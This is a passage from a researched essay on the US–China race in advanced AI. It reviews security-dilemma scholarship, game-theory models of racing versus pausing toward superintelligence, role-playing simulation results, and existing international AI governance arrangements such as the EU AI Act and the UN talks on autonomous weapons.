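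Amodei runs a company and does not speak for the American government. Trump rejected the warnings about AI as a "sick conspiracy" that pleased only China. Leia Wang, a scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, told CBS News that the Chinese government also opposes a slowdown, because it suspects the United States of trying to assert technological dominance. So each government thought a slowdown would help the other. They cannot both be right about who would gain, and the theory of the security dilemma predicts this kind of distrust.

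### Is the race an American story?

In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), the Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argues that the United States is largely alone in racing to build superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues, who cite his work, agree that China does not yet seem determined to get there first.

Good evidence supports this view. Chinese national policy has concentrated on using AI across the economy. ChinaTalk cites estimates that, by October 20, 2026, the largest training runs for released Chinese models had used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, a fifth of the threshold in China's own draft controls. Most leading Chinese companies publish their models' parameters (weights), which would be a strange way to pursue a lead that nobody else could match. Xi warned in June 2026 of a "loss of control" over AI, and a month later he called for countries to work together to keep it under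 human control.

But the size of these training runs reveals little about what Chinese leaders want, because the United States has spent four years restricting the chips they would need for larger ones. The runs might be this size because the government has no wish to race or because it lacks the chips. Publishing weights also helps companies that are behind win customers and trust. Alibaba's chief executive has called AGI the company's main objective. Yoder also points out that a rising state has reason to behave well until it is stronger.

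Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument would not rule out a security dilemma either. If American leaders wrongly believe that China is racing, they may build faster and restrict more exports. Chinese leaders might then conclude that they have to race too.

### Who benefits from talk of a race?

Many people in the United States who warn about China's progress also want less regulation at home. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) calls their argument the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country must give up safety rules to stay ahead. Abiri thinks this belief persists because it suits companies that do not want oversight and politicians who want a simple story.

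As the American government prepared its Action Plan in 2025, OpenAI warned it about "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030". Google wrote that policy decisions would settle a global competition in AI. That May, the House passed a ten-year ban on state AI laws. Supporters said the country needed the ban to avoid losing to China, but it did not become law. In September 2026, Democrats wanted Congress to pass AI safeguards before its recess. Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker of the House, said that rushing them into law would mean losing "the race to China".

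Abiri gives a reason to distrust some of the people who describe a race, but their claims can be true even if they benefit from making them. Warnings about China do not always serve deregulation, since Amodei used one in an essay that argued for slowing down. More important for Abiri's argument, it seems doubtful that the American government would ease its chip controls if companies stopped talking about a race, because the controls began in 2022 with a military justification and have reduced sales at Nvidia, one of the most powerful companies in the industry.

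### Would reassurance work?

Both governments have shown that they can reverse particular measures. In 2025 the United States suspended its subsidiary rule and China suspended its rare-earth controls. KSL reports that the Commerce Department asked Anthropic in June 2026 to bar foreigners from two of its most powerful models, but later lifted the restriction. The 2025 suspensions, however, look more like a trade than reassurance, because each government temporarily gave up one way of hurting the other's economy. The main American restrictions on chips stayed in place.

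Friendly meetings have not changed this. On November 19, 2026, the day the remote-access rule took effect, Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, China. Trump told Xi that as long as they were both in charge, "we are never going to have a problem", according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). The two governments had agreed earlier in the year to talk about AI risks, but neither has made a gesture in AI as hard to fake as Gorbachev's promised withdrawal of 5,000 tanks.

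Survey experiments also suggest that reassurance would be difficult. In a 2024 study, Joshua Kertzer, Ryan Brutger and Kai Quek ran parallel experiments on the public in China and the United States. They tested whether people overlook how their own country's defensive measures look to the other side, and whether imagining the other side's point of view would help. They found evidence of security dilemma thinking, which was especially strong among the Chinese respondents.

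Taking the other side's perspective changed the policies that people supported, often toward escalation. The effect depended on what people already believed. Someone who thinks that Chinese leaders want to dominate Asia may imagine plans for domination when trying to see the world as they do. Butterfield thought governments failed because they could not enter into each other's fear, but the experiment suggests that people who try may see ambition rather than fear.

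*Perspective Taking Through Partisan Eyes*, a separate experiment on nearly 5,000 Americans, had more mixed results. Imagining the viewpoint of a Chinese or Indian leader made only some participants more willing to cooperate. Abbe (2026), in a monograph for American policymakers, warns that such exercises can worsen the conflict between the United States and China, partly because people in the two countries tend to misread each other in different ways.

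Bell and Quek (2025), in *How Intractable is Security Dilemma Thinking?*, tested other remedies. They surveyed people in both countries in early 2020 and again in mid-2023, and prompted them to consider one of four things that should calm their fears:

- the difference between offensive and defensive weapons
- the economic ties between the two countries
- nuclear weapons
- the fact that each side's fear feeds the other's

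None of these appeared to easily reduce respondents' sense of threat. This is a problem for Jervis's theory, which predicts that clearly defensive weapons make people feel much safer. But a survey prompt is very weak reassurance. A government that watched its rival dismantle weapons would have far better evidence than these respondents had.

Kertzer compared 162 experimental treatments that researchers had tried on both political elites and ordinary people, and found that political scientists overstate the differences between the two. The general public may therefore be a reasonable guide to leaders. Leaders may even be harder to reassure than the public, because they usually decide in groups. In an experiment by Kertzer and three colleagues, groups began with a higher estimate of an adversary's resolve than individuals did, and changed their minds less in response to new information.

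Power may make the problem worse. Pomeroy, in *The Damocles Delusion*, finds that people who feel their country is powerful see more threats, because they rely more on gut feelings and prior beliefs. If this holds for leaders, an American lead in AI might not make American leaders feel safe, and growing Chinese strength might not reassure Chinese leaders.

These studies were not about AI, and they tested beliefs, not what governments do. Still, they are evidence against the hope that the two countries would relax if they understood each other better. Toda Peace Institute's *Toward A ‘Reassurance Spiral’ in US-China Relations* identifies domestic politics as another obstacle. Both countries have come to treat each other as a security threat in their domestic politics, so a leader who makes the first conciliatory gesture takes a political risk at home.

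### Goals that need the other side's loss

Some Americans who write about advanced AI openly seek a lasting advantage over China. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) groups them under a "dominance doctrine", which holds that whoever first builds sufficiently advanced AI will be able to overpower everyone else. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, proposed that the United States offer China a deal once it was clear the United States would win. China would get a share of the benefits and a promise that others would not interfere in its affairs. This proposal faces the commitment problem because China could not enforce the deal.

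In a 2024 essay, Amodei hoped that democracies might make their lead in AI last and create an "eternal 1991". Many Americans remember 1991 as the year they won the Cold War, but for the Chinese Communist Party it was the year the Soviet Communist Party lost the state it ruled. Even a Chinese leader with no ambitions beyond China's borders could therefore see this hope as a threat to his rule.

The dispute over political systems is older than the AI boom. Jie (2020), in *The emerging ideological security dilemma between China and the U.S*, argues that ideology strains the relationship most when the two countries lack a strong strategic reason to get along and China's internal development disappoints Americans. Both conditions were present by the end of the 2010s. Mearsheimer, by contrast, doesn't think ideology matters much. He wrote, in a passage quoted in The Strategist's *The ‘regime security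 dilemma’ in US–China relations* (2019), that even a democratic China would behave in much the same way, because democracies care about security as much as other states do.

The clearest conflict of aims is over Taiwan. The Chinese government claims the island and has not ruled out taking it by force, while the United States sells Taiwan weapons and opposes any forced change to its status. Better communication might prevent an accidental war there, but it would not make the two governments' aims compatible. Taiwan also makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, so competition over AI raises the island's value. Rendall and colleagues think an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war.

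Scholars disagree about how far fear explains the rivalry as a whole. Tiong and Li (2023), in *The US-China Security Dilemma*, attribute the recent rise in tensions to an action–reaction process. Van Jackson, in Security in Context's *How to Disrupt Feedback Loops of War in Beijing and Washington*, accepts that such a process could start a war but doubts that either government's intentions are still defensive.

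The American side of the AI rivalry looks most like the "deep" security dilemma that Jervis saw in the Cold War. Many American officials and executives want a lead mainly because they fear what China would do with one, but they can have that lead only if China stays behind. Chinese leaders' aims are harder to judge. They would want to escape the chip controls whether they were frightened or ambitious, and they have not yet had enough chips to show what they would do with more.

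The two countries' aims do not conflict on some AI risks. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, suggested to CBS News that the countries could share ways to protect computer systems and work together to keep AI from terrorists. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment thinks each could also reduce AI's dangers at home for its own national security, whatever the other does.

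## Is it rational for a state to race to superintelligence?

If the builders of a superintelligent system lost control of it, it could harm every country, including their own. The battleships Britain built before 1914 posed no such danger to Britain. Since 2013, researchers have used game theory to study whether the shared danger of losing control gives states a reason to hold back. In their models, a state gains speed by taking fewer precautions. In some, a state does best to race whatever its rival does, while in others it does best to pause if it can trust its rival to pause too. The results differ mainly because the researchers assume different things about how bad losing control would be compared with losing to a rival, and about whether slowing down alone makes a state safer.

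### Cutting corners to win

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) sets out the model that many later ones build on. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and some maximum, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety level wins. A winner with a safety level of 0.8 has an 80 percent chance of success and a 20 percent chance of causing a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 minus its "enmity" toward that rival, a number between 0 and 1.

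The danger depends on what the teams know about each other. If the maximum capability is 2, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams, enmity 1 | Three teams, enmity 1 | Two teams, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 33% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 50% | 19% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 53% | 23% |

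Knowing rivals' capabilities is dangerous here because teams that learn they are close will each cut more corners to get in front. When everyone's capability is public, the leader's safety falls to its lead divided by its enmity. With an enmity of 1, a leader that is 0.3 ahead has only a 30 percent chance of avoiding disaster, while one that is a full point ahead can take every precaution. This contradicts diplomats' usual expectation that openness calms a rivalry. But when enmity is low and cutting corners matters more than skill, making capabilities public can be safer than each team knowing only its own.

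These results depend on two assumptions. The first is that the highest score wins for certain, so even a tiny lead is worth a large risk. The second is that enmity cannot exceed 1 and a disaster is worth 0, so a disaster is no worse than losing to the most hated rival.

### Luck and laggards

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, dropped the first of those assumptions by letting a state with a lower score win by luck. They call a race "decisive" if a small lead makes victory much more likely. When capabilities become public, states that learn they are far apart compete less, while states that learn they are close cut safety drastically. Public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only in highly decisive races, so the earlier warning about openness applies mainly to those. They also found that a race becomes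 more dangerous the more the loser's project can contribute to a disaster.

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe, examines when states will use a technology before they have learned how to make it safe. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the state that is behind (the laggard) is weak, the laggard will not cut corners on safety unless it catches up. A laggard that is both very hostile and nearly as capable as the leader will cut corners for a chance to win, and in that case catching up lowers the risk both states share. Better safety techniques may also reduce risk less than expected, because states respond by using riskier versions of the technology.

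In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager study a bargain that could prevent a race, in which the leader offers to share other discoveries if the laggard gives up the dangerous technology. But when the prize for winning is high, the bargain works only for some sizes of gap between the two.

### RAND's prisoner's dilemma

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models a race to AGI, not superintelligence, between two countries. Each country either keeps to a baseline pace or accelerates by neglecting safety. The first to reach AGI receives *A* and the other receives *B*. At equal speeds, each has an even chance of being first. A country that keeps to the baseline while its rival accelerates has a smaller chance, *x*. If either accelerates, both suffer the same loss, which represents the added danger of catastrophe.

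A country that accelerates against a cautious rival has an expected gain of (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*), where *A* and *B* are the values of first and second place and *x* is the cautious rival's chance of finishing first. The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if this gain is larger than the shared cost, and in a stag hunt if it is smaller. For example, if *A* is 10, *B* is 2 and *x* is 0.25, the gain is 0.25 × 8 = 2. A country will then accelerate if the shared cost is 1, but if the cost is 3 it will stay cautious as long as its rival does.

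If the other country accelerates, however, the best reply is always to accelerate too. This follows from the assumption that one country racing exposes both to the full danger. A country that slows down alone therefore gives up much of its chance of winning without becoming any safer.

Abraham and colleagues also model a game with many rounds, in which AGI arrives by chance in one of them. Restraint can then be rational because of the returns each country earns from ordinary AI in the meantime. In one version, each country chooses a speed and keeps it until AGI arrives. With the numbers above, a shared cost of 1 and a 10 percent chance of AGI arriving in each round, restraint is rational only if the baseline pace earns at least 0.11 more per round than accelerating alone. If the chance is 50 percent, it has to earn at least 1 more. In a prisoner's dilemma, restraint therefore gets harder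 to sustain as AGI gets closer.

### The trust dilemma

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a race to superintelligence is not a prisoner's dilemma. They grant supporters of racing that the first state to build superintelligence could overpower every other, and that states know this and want to survive. If so, they argue, a nuclear-armed rival would see the project as a threat to its existence and might attack it. Losing control of a system that could defeat every army would also be catastrophic, and the system would have to improve so fast to stay ahead of all rivals that there would be little time to develop ways of controlling it. Even if it stayed under control, the few people in charge of it would have enough power to overthrow their own government, which would defeat the purpose of racing to protect democracy.

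Katzke and Futerman conclude that each state would prefer mutual restraint even to racing alone, which makes this a trust dilemma, or stag hunt. In their illustration, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each state, racing alone 2, a mutual race 1, and restraint alone 0. With these payoffs, a state should show restraint if it thinks the chance that its rival will do the same is more than 1/9, or about 11 percent. This is why they think even imperfect verification could be enough to support restraint.

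Their conclusion depends heavily on how much worse racing alone is than mutual restraint. If racing alone were worth 9 instead of 2, a state would have to be more than 50 percent sure that its rival would hold back before it did the same. If it were worth more than 10, the game would be a prisoner's dilemma again. Katzke and Futerman also describe a case in which a state would build superintelligence despite the danger. Suppose American leaders see a 10 percent chance of losing control if they build it, and a 20 percent chance that China will build it if they don't. If they consider the two outcomes equally bad, they will build it. To change their minds, an agreement would have to cut the chance of China building it to less than 10 percent.

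*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026), an essay by a philosophy teacher on the forum LessWrong, gives a rule for when one game turns into the other. Let *k* be how many times worse a catastrophe would be than winning would be good, both measured against a world in which nobody builds superintelligence. Building alone beats a mutual pause only if the chance of catastrophe is below 1/(1 + *k*). This threshold is 50 percent if catastrophe is as bad as winning is good, 10 percent if it is nine times as bad, and 1 percent if it is ninety-nine times as bad. The comparison assumes that the rival is not building, so how much a state would hate to lose matters only once it doubts that the rival will pause.

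One reader of the essay objected that the leader who decides whether to race may see an enormous personal prize. A leader who expects superintelligence to cure aging might see it as a chance to live almost forever. Martin and Kelly (2026), however, call mutual restraint on frontier AI the rational choice for both the United States and China in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*.

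### A model of pausing and racing

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, allow a catastrophe to be worse than losing to the most hated rival, while Armstrong and colleagues treated the two as equally bad. In both models the danger depends on how careful the winner is, so a state that pauses alone does make the world a little safer. Their two states are a Frontrunner and a Laggard, and four quantities describe the situation:

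- **The capability gap (Δ)** is the Frontrunner's lead in computing power, research and other resources. It is 0 if the states are equal.
- **The winner's advantage (*W*)** is how much better it is to win safely than to have the rival win safely. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss is worth 1 − *W*, so when *W* is 1 the loser gets nothing.
- **The cost of lost control (*C*)** is how bad an uncontrolled superintelligence would be for both states, compared with how good a safe win would be. If *C* is 2, it is twice as bad.
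- **Technological uncertainty (σ)** is meant to capture doubt about whether superintelligence is possible and what it would take to build it. But one state always wins in the equations, so σ really measures how much luck decides the race.

Each state chooses between pausing, with a safety level of 1, and racing, with a safety level of 0.85. If a racing state wins, it has a 15 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. A state that pauses makes its system completely safe and can still win. If two equal states both pause, each has a 50 percent chance of winning.

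If both make the same choice, the Frontrunner wins with probability 1/(1 + *e*^(−Δ/σ)), where *e* is about 2.718. A state that races against a paused rival gets the same benefit as if its capability had risen by 0.15. Depending on the four quantities, the states end up in one of four "worlds":

| World | What happens |
|---|---|
| **Safe Harmony** | Both states fear lost control so much that they pause |
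| **Preemption** | Both race, because each fears the other's victory more than it fears lost control |
| **Trust** | Each pauses if it expects the other to pause, and otherwise races |
| **Subversion** | The Frontrunner pauses, but the Laggard races in the hope of overtaking it |

### Two nearly equal states

Take two states with almost no gap between them, where the winner takes everything (*W* = 1) and luck plays a small part (σ = 0.1). The appendix to the paper gives the lowest value of *C* at which each state will pause. If the other state pauses, it is

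(1/0.15) × (1 − *e*^(−1.5)) × 0.5 − 1 ≈ 1.59,

and if the other state races, it is

(0.85/0.15) × (*e*^1.5 − 1) × 0.5 − 1 ≈ 8.86.

The 1.5 is the speed a state gains by racing (0.15) divided by σ. The 0.5 is each state's chance of winning when both make the same choice.

These thresholds are far apart because pausing achieves so much less when the rival is racing:

| One state's choice | The other state's choice | First state's chance of a safe win | Chance of catastrophe |
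|---|---|---|---|
| Pauses | Pauses | 50.0% | 0% |
| Races | Pauses | 69.5% | 12.3% |
| Pauses | Races | 18.2% | 12.3% |
| Races | Races | 42.5% | 15.0% |

If its rival has paused, a state that races raises its chance of a safe win by 19.5 percentage points and the chance of a catastrophic loss of control by 12.3 points. Racing is then not worth the risk if losing control is at least 1.59 times as bad as winning is good. If its rival is racing, a state that pauses lowers its chance of a safe win by about 24 points and the chance of losing control by less than 3 points. Pausing then makes sense only if the state considers losing control almost nine times as bad as winning is good.

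So the two states race if *C* is below 1.59 and pause if it is above 8.86. Between those values they are in the Trust world, where each state's choice depends on how confident it is that its rival will pause. A government that takes the danger more seriously needs less confidence. By the stag hunt formula, it has to be 79 percent sure if *C* is 2, 48 percent sure if *C* is 3, and 20 percent sure if *C* is 5.

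A large gap makes the Frontrunner more willing to pause and the Laggard less willing. If Δ is 0.3, the Frontrunner has a 95 percent chance of winning when both states make the same choice, so it does best to pause whatever the Laggard does. But racing while the Frontrunner pauses raises the Laggard's chance of winning from 5 to 18 percent, so the Laggard will pause only if *C* is at least 3.93. If *C* is 3, two equal states could both pause, but a Laggard this far behind would race.

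### Testing the inputs

The thresholds move a great deal when the inputs change.

| Assumptions for two equal states | Lowest *C* for pausing if the other pauses | Lowest *C* for pausing if the other races |
|---|---|---|
| Original values | 1.59 | 8.86 |
| More luck (σ = 0.2) | 0.76 | 2.16 |
| Smaller winner's advantage (*W* = 0.7) | 0.81 | 5.91 |
| A 5 percent risk from racing | 2.93 | 5.16 |
| A 5 percent risk, with the original gain in speed | 6.77 | 32.1 |

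In the fourth row, a smaller risk surprisingly makes a state more willing to pause when its rival races. This happens because Roussel and colleagues use one number for both the danger of racing and the speed it brings, so a racer that takes a third of the risk gets only a third of the boost. The last row separates the two. If racing were just as fast but only a third as dangerous, a state would have to fear losing control far more before it would hold back. Nobody has measured how much speed a developer gains by skimping on safety.

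Roussel and colleagues chose the 15 percent figure after looking at surveys of AI researchers. The typical estimate of the chance of human extinction is around 5 percent. In a survey of more than 2,700 researchers, between 38 and 51 percent saw at least a 10 percent chance of extremely bad outcomes, and respondents to an earlier survey put the combined chance of bad and extremely bad outcomes at 31 percent. Fifteen percent is a reasonable guess within that range. But those surveys asked about the danger of advanced AI in general, and the figure in the model should cover only the extra danger that comes from racing. If some of the danger would remain during a pause, the model overstates the benefit of pausing.

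The assumption of two players is easier to defend, because few countries have the chips and researchers to compete. Roussel and colleagues do expect that more players would make a pause harder, in line with the three-team results of Armstrong and colleagues. Treating each country as a single player is more doubtful. An American president has to think about an election within four years, and companies have their own reasons to hurry. A pause that would benefit the country could still harm the people who have to order it.

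The biggest doubt is whether governments believe in the danger. In practice *C* has to stand for what leaders think, and Roussel and colleagues argue that official concern is rising. They cite the 28 countries that signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks in 2023 and the government AI safety institutes that followed. Two of the seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence. Most of their evidence about governments dates from 2023 and 2024, and Trump has since dismissed warnings about AI. Xi has talked about losing control of AI, but that does not show what he would give up to prevent it.

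One unconvinced government can be enough to start a race. If one of two equal states puts *C* at 1, it will race whatever the other does. A rival that puts *C* at 5 would prefer a mutual pause, but it will race too, because 5 is below 8.86.

### The case for racing

Supporters of racing doubt that the other side would stop. In October 2025, James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, pointed to Alibaba's plans for superintelligence and warned that an American moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China" (quoted in Roussel et al.). *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes another writer as saying, "Winner takes all, and there is no pause button."

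A more careful version of the argument accepts that superintelligence is dangerous and treats a lead as the way to make it safer. A country two years ahead could spend one year on safety and still finish first. It could also negotiate from strength, as Aschenbrenner proposed. Two of the models give this argument some support. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the leader takes more precautions as its lead grows, and in Roussel and colleagues', a Frontrunner that is far enough ahead pauses regardless of what its rival does.

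However, both results describe a state that already has a large lead. They do not show that a state can get one by racing, since its rival may speed up too. Katzke and Futerman also doubt that a lead would be safe to hold. The leader loses its lead if spies can steal its work, and if they can't, the rival may attack before it is too late. A rival that expects to win has no reason to attack, but then the race is too close for the leader to have time for safety. Only one country can win, and Rendall and colleagues point out that nothing guarantees it would be the United States.

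A country can also try to stay ahead in AI generally without racing to superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman say that when they wrote, the dominant aim in American politics was a general technological advantage over China, and they do not object to that aim. A country could gain such an advantage by using existing models well in factories, hospitals and armed forces. This would still worry a rival, but it would not require building a system that might escape control.

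Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, suggest that the United States prepare for advanced AI by becoming more resilient and developing ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled forces, without trying to win the race or slow it. In the terms of Roussel and colleagues, a country that could withstand coming second would face a smaller winner's advantage (*W*). If *W* falls from 1 to 0.7, a state needs only about half as much fear of losing control before it will join a mutual pause. A country could start these preparations without waiting for an agreement, although some of them might look threatening from abroad.

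### What players did in simulation games

In the models, states calculate correctly. Simulation games show how people behave when they have to bargain, guess and act under pressure. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) describes 43 sessions of *Intelligence Rising*, a role-playing game, held between September 2020 and July 2024. Players usually formed four teams, two representing governments and two representing technology companies. Each turn, they chose policies and divided their research effort, and they could keep their actions secret. If a team reached the most advanced AI in the game, a dice roll helped decide whether it was safe.

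When research was public, the companies almost always raced each other. In quite a few games, the side that was behind attacked to stop the leader. Governments often began negotiating only near the end, and these hurried talks usually failed. Teams agreed to slow down or develop the technology jointly in only a few games, and then at least one team usually broke the agreement in secret. The late failures fit the RAND model, in which restraint becomes harder to sustain as AGI approaches.

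These results are weak evidence about real governments. The findings come from the recollections of three facilitators who also helped design the game and write the paper, and who had kept written records for only 17 of the 43 sessions. Many players came from groups already interested in AI risk. The rules also shaped what happened, since each team had its own victory conditions and, after an agreement, the facilitator privately asked each team whether it wanted to cheat. Even so, people who knew about the danger still raced.

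The facilitators noticed that building up conventional military power could be less destabilizing than building up cyber power, perhaps because teams could see each other's conventional forces but often hid their cyber power. This fits poorly with the idea that rivals are safer when they know less about each other. Teams had the best chance of a good outcome when they recognized the danger early, spent years building trust and agreed on strict verification. Even then, they usually had to roll dice to find out whether the AI was safe.

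## What international rules for AI exist, and do any stand above states?

In those simulation games, governments often left negotiation until near the end, but real governments have started earlier. By December 2026 they had created a UN panel, a European treaty, several series of summits and a dialogue between the United States and China. None of these gives anyone the authority to order either country to stop training a model or give up a weapon. Only the European Union has AI rules that member governments must obey even if they voted against them, and those rules do not cover military AI.

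| Arrangement | Who belongs | Does it bind? | Who checks? | What follows a breach? | Military AI? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **EU AI Act** | 27 EU countries | Yes | European Commission and national authorities | Fines, removal from the market | Exempt |
| **Council of Europe convention** | Countries that ratify it | Yes, once in force | A conference of the parties | Negotiation | Defense excluded |
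| **UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue** | All UN members | No | Nobody | Nothing | Excluded |
| **UN talks on autonomous weapons** | 128 countries | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided | Yes, but only these weapons |
| **Military AI summits (REAIM)** | 35 countries endorsed the 2026 text | No | Nobody | Nothing | Yes |
| **Network of AI institutes** | Nine countries and the EU at its launch | No | Members run tests together | Nothing | Not its purpose |
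| **World AI Cooperation Organization** | Proposed by China | Not under the 2025 proposal | Not settled in that proposal | Not settled in that proposal | Not its stated purpose |
| **Manchester Compact** | Proposed by Britain | To be negotiated | Independent checks, in some form | To be negotiated | To be negotiated |
| **San Francisco Declaration** | The US and nine partners | A political pledge | Each signer enforces its own rules | Nothing | Protects technology with military value |
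| **US–China dialogue and incident channel** | The US and China | No | Nobody | Nothing | Only in a spoken understanding |

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act became law in August 2024 and takes effect in stages. It applies directly in every member country, without a separate national law. Such a law can pass with the approval of the European Parliament and a weighted majority of member governments.

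The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces the rules for general-purpose models. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to evaluate a model, require its developer to reduce a risk, and restrict the model's sale in Europe. It can also fine the developer up to 3 percent of its annual worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which are presumed to include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in China's draft export controls.

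The EU can also penalize its own members. In 2021 its Court of Justice fined Poland €1 million a day for ignoring an order about the discipline of judges. When Poland refused to pay, the Commission deducted the money from EU funds due to Poland. The EU has no army, and a member can leave, as Britain did in 2020. But while a country remains a member, the EU has a kind of power over it that no institution has over the United States and China.

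European governments did not extend this power to their armed forces. The Act does not cover AI systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes, and the EU's founding treaties make national security the sole responsibility of each member government. France can therefore build an AI targeting system without the Commission's approval. If a company sells the same model to shops and to an army, the Commission can examine the commercial product but not how the army uses its copy.

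The Act's duties also fall mainly on companies that put AI on the European market. They may not cover a model that an American or Chinese laboratory uses only internally, even though a government worried about a sudden shift in power would care most about that kind of model.

### Civilian AI beyond the EU

The Council of Europe is a human rights organization with 46 member countries, separate from the EU. Its convention on AI, the first international treaty on the subject, opened for signature in September 2024. The United States, Britain, Israel and the EU signed it at once, and Canada and Japan followed in 2025. China took no part in drafting it. The treaty takes effect after five signatories, including at least three Council members, have ratified it, meaning formally accepted it as binding.

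Governments that ratify the convention promise to keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They report to a conference of the parties on what they have done and settle disputes by negotiation. The convention excludes national defense, and a government may leave out activities that protect its national security.

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created two bodies with almost universal membership but no power to make rules. One is a scientific panel of 40 experts, who are supposed to summarize the evidence on AI each year without telling governments what to do. The other is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an annual meeting of governments, companies and other groups. The Assembly scheduled the first meeting for Geneva in July 2026 and the second for New York in 2027. Both bodies cover only civilian AI. The United States still voted against the panel's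 membership in February 2026, when the Assembly approved it 117 to 2.

The UN Security Council comes closer to an authority above states, because all UN members have agreed to carry out its decisions. It could in principle order a country to stop an AI project that threatened the peace. But the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France can each veto such an order, so the Council cannot restrain the countries that lead in AI unless they agree.

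General AI summits began at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023 and continued in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. They produced voluntary declarations, and the signatories have changed from one to the next. The United States and China both signed at Bletchley, but in Paris in February 2025 China signed and the United States and Britain refused.

Technical cooperation has been easier. In November 2024, nine countries and the EU, but not China, launched a network of AI safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced models. Several institutes have since changed their names to stress security or standards instead of safety. The members compare methods and run joint tests, but they cannot stop a company from releasing a model.

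China and Britain have each proposed something broader. In July 2025 the Chinese premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably with its headquarters in Shanghai. China presented it as a way to coordinate policy and share the benefits of AI, especially with developing countries. On November 30, 2026, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a Manchester Compact covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial uses of AI. Britain wants to pursue it in 2027, when it chairs the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States and China.

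### Rules among friends

Some agreements protect their members' technology from outsiders. On November 15, 2026, the United States and nine partners, including Japan, India, Britain and the United Arab Emirates, signed the San Francisco Declaration. Tseng (2026) reports in *Beijing Bristles As US, 9 Allies Sign AI Supply Chain Pact* that the signers promised to work together to keep sensitive technologies from "hostile actors" who could gain a military or intelligence advantage from them. They plan five working groups, including one on AI security.

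The declaration does not name China, but the Chinese foreign ministry objected the next day to "forming exclusive groupings". China also formed AI partnerships with 28 nations, mostly developing countries, at a conference in Shanghai in July 2026, according to Asia Times (2026). Xi later proposed an open-source AI community for BRICS, a group of large emerging economies.

Agreements like these may reduce mistrust among their members. Between the two groups, they can have the same effect as Bressia's alliance with Arland's neighbor.

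### Autonomous weapons

The longest-running talks on military AI concern lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human approving each strike. A person activates the weapon but may not know exactly what it will hit or when. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) stresses that many military drones are not autonomous in this sense, and that some autonomous weapons do not use AI.

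Existing humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons. An army must distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions, whatever weapon it uses. Governments disagree about whether to add specific prohibitions and limits under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member countries. Its protocols restrict mines and incendiary weapons and ban blinding lasers. Governments agreed to the laser ban in 1995, before any army had used such weapons widely, so they can act early when no major power thinks it needs the weapon.

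The convention's members met in Geneva in November 2026 to review it. A group of government experts had already agreed on elements of possible rules, but not on whether the rules should be binding. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, asked the conference to start negotiating a binding treaty, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. About 100 countries supported binding rules. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, and because the convention works by consensus, a single objection would have been enough to block them.

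The News' *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports that Russian objections over procedure had also forced the cancellation of several formal meetings that week. On November 21, the delegates reached a compromise that gives the expert group two years to write an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding.

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement", and the chair of the conference agreed. After more than ten years of discussion, it commits governments to drafting a text, but the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, had wanted a finished treaty by the end of 2026. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the outcome and asked governments to honor a call for negotiations that 163 states had supported in a General Assembly committee in October, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons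 regulation* (2026).

The General Assembly can approve a resolution by majority vote, but such resolutions are not binding. The weapons convention can produce binding rules, but only by consensus among its members. The countries that want a treaty could negotiate one elsewhere, as supporters of a ban on antipersonnel mines did in 1997. That treaty made most of its members give up the mines. But the United States, Russia and China never joined, and Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have recently left because they feared Russia.

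### Summits on military AI

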